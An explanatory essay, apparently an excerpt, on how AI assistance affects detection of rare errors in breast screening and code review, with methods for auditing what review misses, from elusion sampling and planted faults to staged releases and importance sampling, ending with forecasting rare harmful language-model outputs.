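In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professional radiologists weigh AI advice correctly. If they did, extra information could only help them on average. The radiologists did better with contextual information that the AI lacked, but AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

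The finding that radiologists give AI too little weight fits results from actual screening. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports a trial with nearly 55,000 women in which radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust a human's opinion as the AI's. These results don't rule out automation bias, because a radiologist can underuse AI in general and still rely on it too much in particular cases.

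Suppose she sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 40% chance of cancer, or odds of 2 to 3. The software marks nothing, as happens on 20% of scans with cancer and 90% of healthy scans. The lack of a mark should therefore multiply the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The chance of cancer falls to 13%, and she might reasonably dismiss the shadow.

This calculation assumes that the software is as likely to find a faint cancer as any other. If it misses 60% of cancers as faint as this one, the lack of a mark should multiply the odds of cancer by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, which leaves a 31% chance of cancer. She treats the software's errors as independent of her own, so she takes the lack of a mark as strong evidence against cancer in the cases that are hard for both of them. If she gave the software's output less weight on every scan, she would reduce this error but also give too little weight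 to many correct marks.

To avoid the mistake, radiologists would need to know the software's miss rate for each kind of cancer, and they may not use even an average rate correctly. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) found that radiologists interpreted CAD output poorly when they had only the relevant probabilities.

The 2023 version of Agarwal's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

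### Trials in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
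|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women with a false alarm | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, are the best available sign of what screening missed, although some were not yet visible at screening. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not cause a large rise in interval cancers, but weak evidence that it reduced them.

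The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may have saved some lives, but some of these cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The extra cancers also account for most of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

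MASAI is consistent with Taib's experiment. Radiologists in the trial may well have missed some cancers because the software gave them a low score, but the software also helped them find others, and the trial measured the combined result. It could not have detected harm to a small group of women. A subgroup of 1% of the AI group would contain about 530 women, and at the standard rate about one of them would have an interval cancer. If the AI tripled that rate, there would be about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

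A Spanish study published in March 2026 examined a bolder arrangement, in which radiologists never read the examinations that AI rates as low-risk. This removes automation bias for those examinations, but it also means that no radiologist can catch a cancer the software overlooked. In Taib's figures, for every 100 cancers that the AI missed, readers found 71 alone and 39 with AI. They would have found none if the AI had removed those scans. By this rough comparison, exclusion loses 71 detections per 100 missed cancers, more than twice the 32 lost when readers use AI. Exclusion can still be worthwhile if the software excludes only scans with extremely low scores, so that very few cancers are among them, and radiologists spend the time they save on more suspicious scans.

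Excluding some scans from human review still leaves cancers rare among the scans that people read. In an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half of the scans would raise the prevalence among the rest to only 0.8%. Radiologists would still be looking for rare targets, and rarity can make them miss more.

### How the average can improve while a rare group loses

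In an eye-tracking experiment described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it marked and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved overall, according to RSNA (2025). The same shift in attention can help readers find cancers in marked areas and cause them to miss cancers elsewhere.

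The net effect on cancers found is

(cancers the AI marks × rise in the reader's detection rate) − (cancers the AI misses × fall in the reader's detection rate).

Suppose the AI marks 80 of 100 cancers, and a mark raises the reader's chance of reporting a cancer by 15 percentage points. The reader then reports 12 more of the marked cancers. If her chance of finding the other 20 falls by 32 points, as in Taib's experiment, she misses about six more of those, for a net gain of about six. Apart from the 32 points, these numbers are invented, as are those in the next table.

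With this gain and loss per cancer, AI helps if it marks more than 0.32/(0.32 + 0.15), or 68%, of the cancers. The same threshold applies within each kind of cancer, so the AI can mark well over 68% of all cancers but far less than 68% of a rare kind. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 cancers are of a rare kind, and the AI marks 90% of the common ones but only 20% of the rare ones.

| Kind of cancer | Number | Marked by AI | Gained | Missed by AI | Lost | Net effect |
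|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 855 | 128 | 95 | 30 | +98 |
| Rare | 50 | 10 | 1.5 | 40 | 13 | −11 |
| All | 1,000 | 865 | 130 | 135 | 43 | +87 |

With the software, readers find 87 more cancers overall but 11 fewer of the rare kind. If they would have found 71% of the rare cancers without the software, they now find 48%. A hospital that counted only total detections would rightly see a clear improvement. Whether the overall result is acceptable depends on how dangerous the rare cancers are and how many more false alarms come with the extra detections.

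In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. An instructor who looked only at the overall figure would have missed this decline.

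Better software misses fewer cancers, but each miss may do more harm. When misses are rare, readers get few reminders that an unmarked scan can contain cancer, and they may search less. This harm is limited because readers can't lose more cancers than they would have found alone. Suppose an improved AI missed 5 cancers in 100 instead of 20, and readers responded by ignoring every scan it left unmarked. They would have found 71% of those 5 alone, so they would lose between three and four, compared with about six before the improvement.

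Software can improve on average by getting better only at common cancers, without finding more of the rare kind. If it still missed 40 of the 50 rare cancers and readers stopped searching unmarked scans, the loss among those 40 would rise from about 13 to 28, even as overall results improved.

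## Measurements of AI code review

It is hard to measure how much an AI code reviewer misses, because nothing reveals every fault in a program the way years of follow-up can show which women had cancer. Researchers have instead tracked what programmers do with AI comments in real projects, and tested AI reviewers on faults people had already found.

### From proposed change to merged code

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposed set of edits to the main program. On sites such as GitHub, automatic tests run on the new code, reviewers read the edits and comment on them, and someone with authority merges the change (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026).

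An AI reviewer typically runs when a pull request opens. It collects the changed lines, the surrounding code and sometimes a map of file dependencies (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, 2026). A language model then looks for problems. Some tools discard probable false alarms or rank comments by severity before posting them.

Suppose a programmer edits 12 of the online shop's files in one pull request and introduces a fault in the recovery routine. The fault can drop out of sight at any of these points:

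- The tool leaves the file out because the model can read only a limited amount of text.
- The model reads the file but doesn't notice the fault.
- The model notices the fault, but a filter discards the comment or ranks it too low for anyone to read.
- The human reviewer sees no comment on the file and skips it, or approves the whole pull request without reading it.
- The programmer reads a correct comment and dismisses it.

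A dismissed comment stays on the record, but in most of the other cases the merged change looks the same as one with no fault.

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of programmers used AI to choose which changes deserved attention, 15% to choose between comments and 13% to choose between pull requests.

### Review conversations in 300 projects

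*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations from 2022 to 2025 about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. AI agents started 56% of the conversations and people started the rest.

More than 95% of the AI agents' opening comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand the code, for example by asking why the author was removing something. The AI comments were also longer, at about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code, compared with four for human comments.

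Programmers adopted 16.6% of the replacement code that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of what people suggested. For suggestions about defects, the figures were 16.7% and 53.7%. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit brought the line closer to the suggested code and the project merged the pull request.

AI agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, but about 14,500 from each group were adopted. About 5,500 of the AI agents' adopted suggestions addressed defects, compared with about 330 of people's. However, these counts leave out many defects that people described in words, because people included replacement code in only 21% of the conversations they started, while AI agents did so in 57% of theirs.

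A low adoption rate doesn't mean that the unadopted suggestions were wrong. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. About 29% were incorrect, but in another 24% the programmer had fixed the problem in a different way. These suggestions may not be typical, because about 86% of the conversations that AI agents started ended after the first comment.

The study can't provide a miss rate for either group, because its data comes from conversations and so excludes faults that nobody commented on.

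### Tests built from reviewers' comments

To estimate a miss rate, researchers need a list of faults that a reviewer should have found. Most take this list from what human reviewers wrote.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests, each with at least two substantive human comments. Eight models reviewed 100 of them, and another model judged whether their comments matched the human ones. Given only the edits and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised.

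All eight models scored lower overall when Kumar added information about the surrounding code. Even the longest input was only about 2,500 tokens, far less than a tool that can search a whole program might read, so the result doesn't establish how much context a reviewer should have.

Zhang and colleagues judged AI review comments by the fixes they led to, not by their wording. They turned 234 human comments into automatic tests that failed on the original code and passed once someone had fixed the problem. They then gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which edited the code. If a test now passed, the reviewer got credit for finding that issue.

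The four AI tools passed between 20% and 32% of the tests. Human reviewers scored 100%, but only because Zhang and colleagues excluded issues that the coding agent couldn't fix by following the human comment.

The scoring was also strict. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a text field limited to 200 characters with one that had no limit. Claude Code pointed out that 200 might be too few but suggested raising the limit instead of removing it, so it failed the test. Like this one, 82% of the tests checked for particular text or structure in the code. On the 42 tests that ran the code and checked its behaviour, three tools passed 38% and the fourth passed 31%.

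Benchmarks like these can't measure whether an AI finds faults in code that human reviewers skipped. If nobody read the recovery routine, nobody commented on it, so an AI that finds a fault there gets no credit. Kumar's selection rule makes this worse by excluding every pull request that people approved without comment, which is where a neglected fault is most likely to be.

AI reviewers raise valid points that people didn't. Zhang and colleagues inspected 92 AI comments by hand and judged 77 of them useful, including many on matters outside the tests. But there is no list of the faults in neglected code, so the fraction of those faults that the AI found is unknown.

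### Tests built from bugs found later

A better list for this purpose would contain faults that got past human review. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built one from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. They traced the lines each fix replaced back to the pull request that introduced them. An AI then reviewed that earlier pull request without being told it contained a bug.

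One of the bugs was in Django, a framework for building websites. Django could crash when a programmer removed a database index (a structure that speeds up searches) if a rule against duplicate entries covered the same columns. The code looked for an index on those columns, found two matches and stopped. Both features are ordinary, but using them on the same columns is unusual.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, tested more AI reviewers on the same set of 174 bugs. The table compares all four studies.

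| Study | Source of known faults | AI reviewers | Known faults found | Quality of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | Human comments | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, Mistral Small | 21–31% | 19–42% fabricated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human comments | Claude Code, Codex, Devin, PR-Agent | 20–32% | 84% useful in a small sample |
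| Pereira and colleagues, first version | Bugs found later | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | 18–33% | 3–5% identified the known bug |
| Pereira and colleagues, second version | Bugs found later | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemini Code Assist | 7–34% | 53–90% useful |

The best result in the last two rows, about a third, came from telling a model to reread the code and look for bugs it had missed. The original reviewers had missed all the bugs tested in these rows, so finding a third of them would be a large improvement if programmers could tell which of the model's comments were right. People score 100% on one kind of benchmark and 0% on the other because of how the benchmarks are built, so neither kind shows whether people or AI systems are better reviewers.

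In the first version, GPT-5.2 made about eight comments per pull request when it read the code once, and only about one comment in 28 identified the known bug. This ratio understates the value of the comments because each pull request had only one known bug. Even if GPT-5.2 had found all 174 known bugs with the same number of comments, only 13% of its comments would have counted as correct.

Counting useful comments doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends on the judge. In the second version, three models graded the same set of GPT-5-mini's comments. One rated 37% of them useful, another 75% and the third 96%. Their estimates of the share of known bugs GPT-5-mini had found were much closer, between 21% and 26%.

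A tool can also make useful comments and still miss most bugs. On average, the three models rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that asked its programmers whether the comments were helpful might be pleased with the tool and never learn how many bugs it missed.

These bugs are more relevant to this question than human comments are, but they don't represent everything that review misses. Someone had to encounter and report each bug, so faults in code that almost never runs are probably underrepresented. Pereira and colleagues also excluded bugs that they couldn't trace to a single pull request, and this would remove many faults that arise when two changes interact. The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, which would make their scores too high.

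The percentages are a poor guide to what the best current system could find. GPT-5.2 is the newest OpenAI model among the named reviewers, and newer models might do better. Pereira and colleagues used the later GPT-5.4 only to grade comments. The AI reviewers in their study also couldn't run code or use other tools, except possibly Gemini Code Assist, whose workings are not public.

### Rare kinds of fault inside a good average

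Pereira and colleagues also sorted the bugs by severity. After rereading, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the 56 high-severity bugs and 27% of the 105 medium ones. The higher rate for high-severity bugs is encouraging, but people working with AI may not see the same benefit. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

There is much less evidence about rare kinds of bug. Of the 174 bugs, 144 were errors in the structure or logic of the code. Only 11 involved misunderstood requirements, badly specified data or memory errors, the three rarest categories. GPT-5.2 found none of the 11 after rereading. A model that could find 20% of such bugs would still have about a 9% chance of missing all 11, so Pereira and colleagues were right to draw no conclusions from these groups.

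As in Airport Scanner, a good average can hide a weak stratum. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 95% of the faults in a group that makes up 98% of the total, and 30% of the faults in the other 2%. Its overall recall, the fraction of all faults that it finds, is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 30% = 93.7%.

If the reviewer found none of the rare faults, its recall would still be 93.1%. A benchmark of 174 faults drawn from this mixture would contain only three or four rare ones. Researchers would therefore have to collect rare faults deliberately, as with the scans of women with implants.

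Sorting bugs by type also doesn't show whether AI review helps more in neglected code, because a logic error can occur in a frequently read checkout page or a rarely read recovery routine. To find out, researchers would have to record how much human attention each file had received before the bug appeared, then compare detection rates between files that had received more attention and those that had received less.

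### Misses that reviewers share

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. But like the pump's two yearly tests, they may share blind spots. If each misses a fraction *p* and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same defect 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, of the time. The second reviewer then catches 40% of what the first one missed, instead of the 80% expected if their misses were independent.

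The results from Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how often AI reviewers miss the same issues. All four tools missed the same 58.5% of issues, compared with about 31% expected if they had missed issues independently.

The tools could produce this result without sharing a particular blind spot. The total would be about the same if none of the four could find about 57% of the issues, perhaps because finding them required knowledge of a project's customs, and the tools were independent on the rest. Either way, a fifth tool of the same kind would probably find few additional issues.

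People and AI systems may overlap less in what they miss. For issues that people had raised, the four tools passed 31% to 38% of the tests that ran the code. GPT-5.2 found 27% to 33% of the bugs that people had let through. If AI reviewers mostly missed the same problems as people, the second range should be much lower than the first. The comparison is weak because the two benchmarks used different projects, tools and scoring, but it is some reason to expect a person and an AI to catch more together than two similar AI systems would.

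Using the same AI to write and review code seems especially risky, because it may misunderstand a task in the same way both times. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations that began with an AI agent reviewing AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. They didn't measure whether it missed more faults than a different agent would have.

### When there is more code than people can review

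AI also changes how much code people have to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 survey respondents said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company, AI-written pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Approvals without any comment also roughly doubled.

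The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, but the number without human review grew about ninefold because the total also rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them had none.

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in failures. Per developer, pull requests that undo an earlier change rose to 1.4 times their previous number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share that undo a change fell. But programmers usually undo a change because they have noticed a problem, so this measure is weak evidence about latent faults that may take years to appear.

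Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that AI had helped write. The gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes, so a few prolific people may have caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell below 30%, although it had been only about 50% before AI tools were in use.

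The best argument for AI review is that it can read changes nobody else will. A human reviewer may tire, hurry through the last files in the list, or avoid a module that nobody understands. An AI reviewer can apply the same procedure to every file in every pull request, if the files fit in its context window.

A rough calculation shows how much this might help at a company like the one above. Suppose people find 70% of the defects in the pull requests they review, AI finds a third of the defects in those it reviews, and their misses are independent. Suppose also that AI review is spread evenly over the pull requests, and that programmers fix every defect either reviewer points out. The detection rates are assumptions, but the shares of pull requests reviewed come from the company.

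| Situation | Reviewed by a person | Reviewed by AI | Defects that get through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 89% | 19% | 35 |
| At the end | 68% | 84% | 38 |
| At the end, if programmers act on only half of the AI's correct comments | 68% | 84% | 45 |
| At the end, without AI review | 68% | 0% | 52 |

Under these assumptions, AI review makes up for most of the lost human review if programmers act on what it finds, but not for the growth in the amount of code. If defects rose in proportion to pull requests, about 117 would now get through for every 35 that did before.

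## Methods for checking what routine review skips

The detection rates in the last calculation were assumptions. A company can't learn its own rates from its records, because they don't include faults that nobody noticed. It has to look for missed faults among the items that review passed, or create faults on purpose and see whether review catches them.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court that wants software to predict which defendants will fail to appear can learn from those a judge released before trial, but nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain selective labels, which are outcomes that people can observe only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have long studied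 a similar problem. If doctors give the definitive test only to some patients, such as those they already suspect of having a disease, they can misjudge the accuracy of their first test.

Suppose an AI code reviewer flags 1,000 of 10,000 changes. Of the flagged changes, 80 are faulty, and so are 40 of the 9,000 it passes. If programmers examine only the flagged changes, they find 80 faults, all of which the AI flagged, so its recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 80/120, or 67%.

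Now suppose they also examine a random 5% of the passed changes and find two faults. Each examined change represents 20 passed ones, so the two faults imply about 40 among all the passed changes, and the recall estimate returns to 80/120, or 67%. Counting the two faults without this weighting would give 80/82, or 98%, which is still far too high.

The factor of 20 is right only if the programmers chose the changes at random. If they chose suspicious-looking changes, they may have used unrecorded knowledge, such as which colleague had been in a hurry. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this situation and derives a range for the answer in some cases. Its method gives a single figure only if we assume that selection depended entirely on recorded information and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. De-Arteaga,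 Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when all the relevant information is recorded. For example, if programmers never examine test files, there are no examined test files to weight more heavily.

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have developed some of the most detailed methods for sampling passed items. In US civil cases, each side may have to search millions of documents for those the other side has requested. Software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones, and their decisions retrain the software. When the readers are finding few relevant documents, they stop and discard the rest unread. Lawyers then use a random sample of the discarded documents, called an elusion test, to estimate how many are relevant. ACEDS, an association of specialists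 in electronic legal documents, explains that the test became popular partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a useful sample of the whole collection would take too long to read.

Suppose a review passes 100,000 items, and a random sample of 300 of them contains no misses. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the passed items, or 1,000, could still be misses. A clean sample of 3,000 would lower that limit to about 100. If the review found 400 faults, its recall could be as low as 29% given the smaller sample, or 80% given the larger one.

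An elusion test cannot reveal relevant documents that people read and wrongly rejected, because those are not in the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the problem with an invented collection of five million documents:

| What happened to the documents | Number | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read and accepted them | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
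| People read and rejected them | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software discarded them unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who sampled only the discard pile would assume that people had judged every document correctly, and would calculate a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

The gap can be just as large in practice. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which 24 people and ranking software searched 45,004 documents from an archive about opioids. An elusion test estimated their recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them, and by his judgement their recall was 64%. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 53% to 74%, but even the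 upper end is far below 100%. A generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents, though it also flagged more irrelevant ones. It took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team.

ACEDS also reports a 2024 comparison using 169,000 documents from a real case, in which elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks on what defendants hand over.

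The sample sizes in the table come from an order by the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018). The order requires an expert to read all 3,000 sampled documents mixed together, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had classified it. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove it, because the importance of the missed documents also matters. According to ACEDS, judges in two later cases rejected plans that relied on an elusion test alone and required samples from the same three groups. The main drawback is the expert's time, which would be 50 hours at one minute per document.

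Even this order leaves a gap, because the collection is treated as complete when the review begins and nobody samples the documents that a keyword search has already removed. ACEDS points out that such losses compound. If the keyword search keeps 50% of the relevant documents and the review finds 70% of those, the overall recall is 35%. An audit of an AI code reviewer would have the same gap if it sampled only the files the model had read and left out those that were too long for it.

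### Measuring the rate before moving effort

Samples can also show where additional reviews would find the most faults. Suppose one stratum has 95,000 items, of which 0.1% are faulty, and another has 5,000, of which 2% are faulty. If reviewers detect 70% of the faults in the items they read, 5,000 reviews would find, on average, 70 faults in the small stratum but only 3.5 in the large one. If the small stratum's true fault rate is also 0.1%, the average would be 3.5 in either stratum.

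A team should therefore measure the rate before it moves its reviewers. It could read 300 random items from the small stratum and move the reviewers there only if it finds at least two faults. This rule would wrongly leave the reviewers in place about 8% of the time if the true rate is 2%, and wrongly move them about 2% of the time if the true rate is 0.1%. The pilot uses 6% of the 5,000 reviews, and the team would have to read those items anyway if it moves its reviewers.

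The same rule works badly if the team applies it to many strata. If the team tests 40 small strata that all have a true rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one looks dangerous is about 54%. The team can guard against this by drawing a second sample from any stratum that looks dangerous and judging the stratum by the new sample alone.

Reviewers should consider how much harm a fault does as well as how often faults occur. If a fault in the large stratum does more than 20 times as much harm as one in the small stratum, they should keep checking the large stratum, even if the small stratum's fault rate is 2%.

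### Faults planted on purpose

Airport screening systems can insert an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then reveal that the threat was artificial after the screener responds. The airport knows how many threats it planted, so it can calculate a miss rate without waiting for a real weapon. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal workload.

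A software team could plant faults in proposed changes to measure how many its AI and human reviewers miss. If the reviewers miss 30 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 22% to 40%. Planted faults would also help the team interpret random samples of changes that passed review, because the people who check those samples miss faults too. Suppose they find no faults in a sample of 300 from 100,000 passed changes. If they catch only 70% of planted faults, the upper limit on the number of faulty changes that passed is about 1,430 instead of 1,000.

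Planted faults measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. A team can partly avoid this limitation by reusing old bugs that once got through review, since nobody had to imagine those. The team must also keep the planted faults out of the released program, for example by checking for them automatically just before each release.

Planting faults to make reviewers more alert is harder to justify. Suppose 1,000 changes contain ten serious defects. The team would have to add 100 faulty changes to raise the prevalence from 1% to 10%. In the experiment with tools hidden among overlapping objects, people missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%. If code reviewers responded in the same way, they would read 100 extra changes to find one or two more of the ten real defects. In breast screening, adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over double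 screening.

### Making error handlers run

Programmers can also test rarely run code by creating the conditions that trigger it. In fault injection, a tester makes an operation fail while the program is running, for example by cutting a network connection or making a disk report that it is full. Stoica and colleagues found 42 retry bugs by adding such errors to existing tests.

To trigger a particular error handler, a tester can work backwards from it. Suppose the online shop's recovery routine has a handler for a lost database connection. The tester finds the operations during which the connection could be lost. She then sets up a test shop with 1,000 orders, starts restoring them, and cuts the connection after 500. Finally, she checks that the restored shop contains each order exactly once, because otherwise an empty handler might pass the test.

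Writing such tests for the 2,652 error handlers in HDFS would take one programmer about 66 working weeks, at one hour per test. A tool such as Aspirator can find the most obvious mistakes first, and the team can then write tests for the handlers that protect stored data.

Emergency procedures for staff need to be practised, just as a standby pump needs to be run under load. During Cloudflare's two outages in late 2025, its own security systems kept engineers from reaching the tools they needed for repairs, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare has since created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures. Such a drill takes many people away from other work, but it can reveal a broken login route before staff need it in an emergency.

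### Releasing changes in stages

Some faults will get past every review, so companies also limit how much damage a new fault can do. In a staged release, a change goes first to a small group of users. Software monitors error rates and other signs of trouble, and restores the previous version if they get worse. Otherwise, the change goes out to larger groups.

Cloudflare already released new software in this way, starting with its own employees and then its free customers. But both outages began with configuration changes, which alter how existing software behaves. At the time, Cloudflare sent these changes to its whole network within seconds.

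In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have avoided both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes and releases them gradually. Where possible, a program that can't read a new configuration now keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare also split the system that runs customers' own code into separate copies for different groups of customers, so a faulty update should affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it. Engineers started more than 50 releases of that system in one week.

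Staged release suits these two failures because both appeared as soon as the change arrived. It is much worse at finding faults that rarely cause trouble. If a fault would cause one failure a day across the whole network, a first stage that lasts an hour and carries 1% of the traffic has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of exposing it. The early users may also differ from later ones. If the first stage includes only free customers, it will not expose a fault in a feature that only paying customers use, however long the stage lasts.

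Gradual release also delays urgent changes, such as security fixes and updates to systems that must keep up with attackers. Cloudflare says it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly, so the delay may usually be acceptable.

Cloudflare has written its engineering standards as short rules that AI reviewers check across all of its code. One rule forbids an instruction that crashes a program when an operation fails, except in tests and build scripts. If the AI finds a possible violation, a person must also review the change. This could stop programmers from repeating known mistakes, but the rules come from experts' experience and past incidents, so they won't cover mistakes of a kind nobody has thought of. This account comes from Cloudflare's own report, in which the company doesn't say how many faulty changes the system has stopped or whether outages have become rarer.

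### Simulating rare events more often

Some failures are too rare to find by running a system or an ordinary simulation of it. Bae and Thorp (1998), in *An Importance Sampling Application*, explain how many simulations an engineer would need to estimate the probability *ρ* of a cascading power failure to within 20%, with 95% confidence. The estimate from *N* runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(*Nρ*), and setting 1.96 times this equal to 0.2 gives *N* ≈ 100/*ρ*. For a probability of one in a million, the engineer would need 100 million runs.

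Importance sampling reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making the rare events more likely in the simulation and correcting for the change. Suppose a cascade happens only if three relays act wrongly, each independently with a probability of 1%. The true probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the simulation raises each relay's probability to 50%, the cascade occurs in one run out of eight. The engineer counts each occurrence as 0.01³/0.5³, or 0.000008, instead of 1. The average over many runs is then 0.125 × 0.000008, which is again one in a million. This correction works like the factor of 20 in the code-review sample, except that it lowers the weight of each occurrence instead of raising it.

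Bae and Thorp applied the method to a simplified model of the western North American grid. 1,000 runs starting from the loss of one line produced 163 different sequences of failures that cut off part of the network. Only seven contributed noticeably to the total probability, and the most likely one accounted for 78% of it. All seven included the same two other lines, so engineers would have good reason to inspect the relays on those lines first.

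In *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) used a later version of the model to study the effect of making every relay more reliable. Large blackouts became less likely but remained much more common than they would be if outages were independent. Chen and colleagues note that improving every line equally would waste money, because some lines matter far more than others.

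The method requires only modest computation, but its results depend on the model. Bae and Thorp assumed a 9% probability of hidden failure for this example, and a simulation can produce only the kinds of failure that its designers included.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because a model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may answer billions of requests after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. They suggested importance sampling as a way to make their method more efficient, but did not use it.

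The method works because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a request produces a dangerous answer in three of 1,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is 0.3%. One answer per request would probably look safe, but repeated answers show how likely each request is to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues then extrapolated from the requests with the highest elicitation probabilities to larger numbers of requests.

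Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10⁴ among 100 requests and 1 in 10³ among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Jones and colleagues found that the exponent tends to shrink by about the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. It would then be 2.25 for 10,000 requests, a probability of about 1 in 180, and about 1.69 for 100,000 requests, a probability of about 1 in 49. To make a real forecast, they fitted this pattern to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

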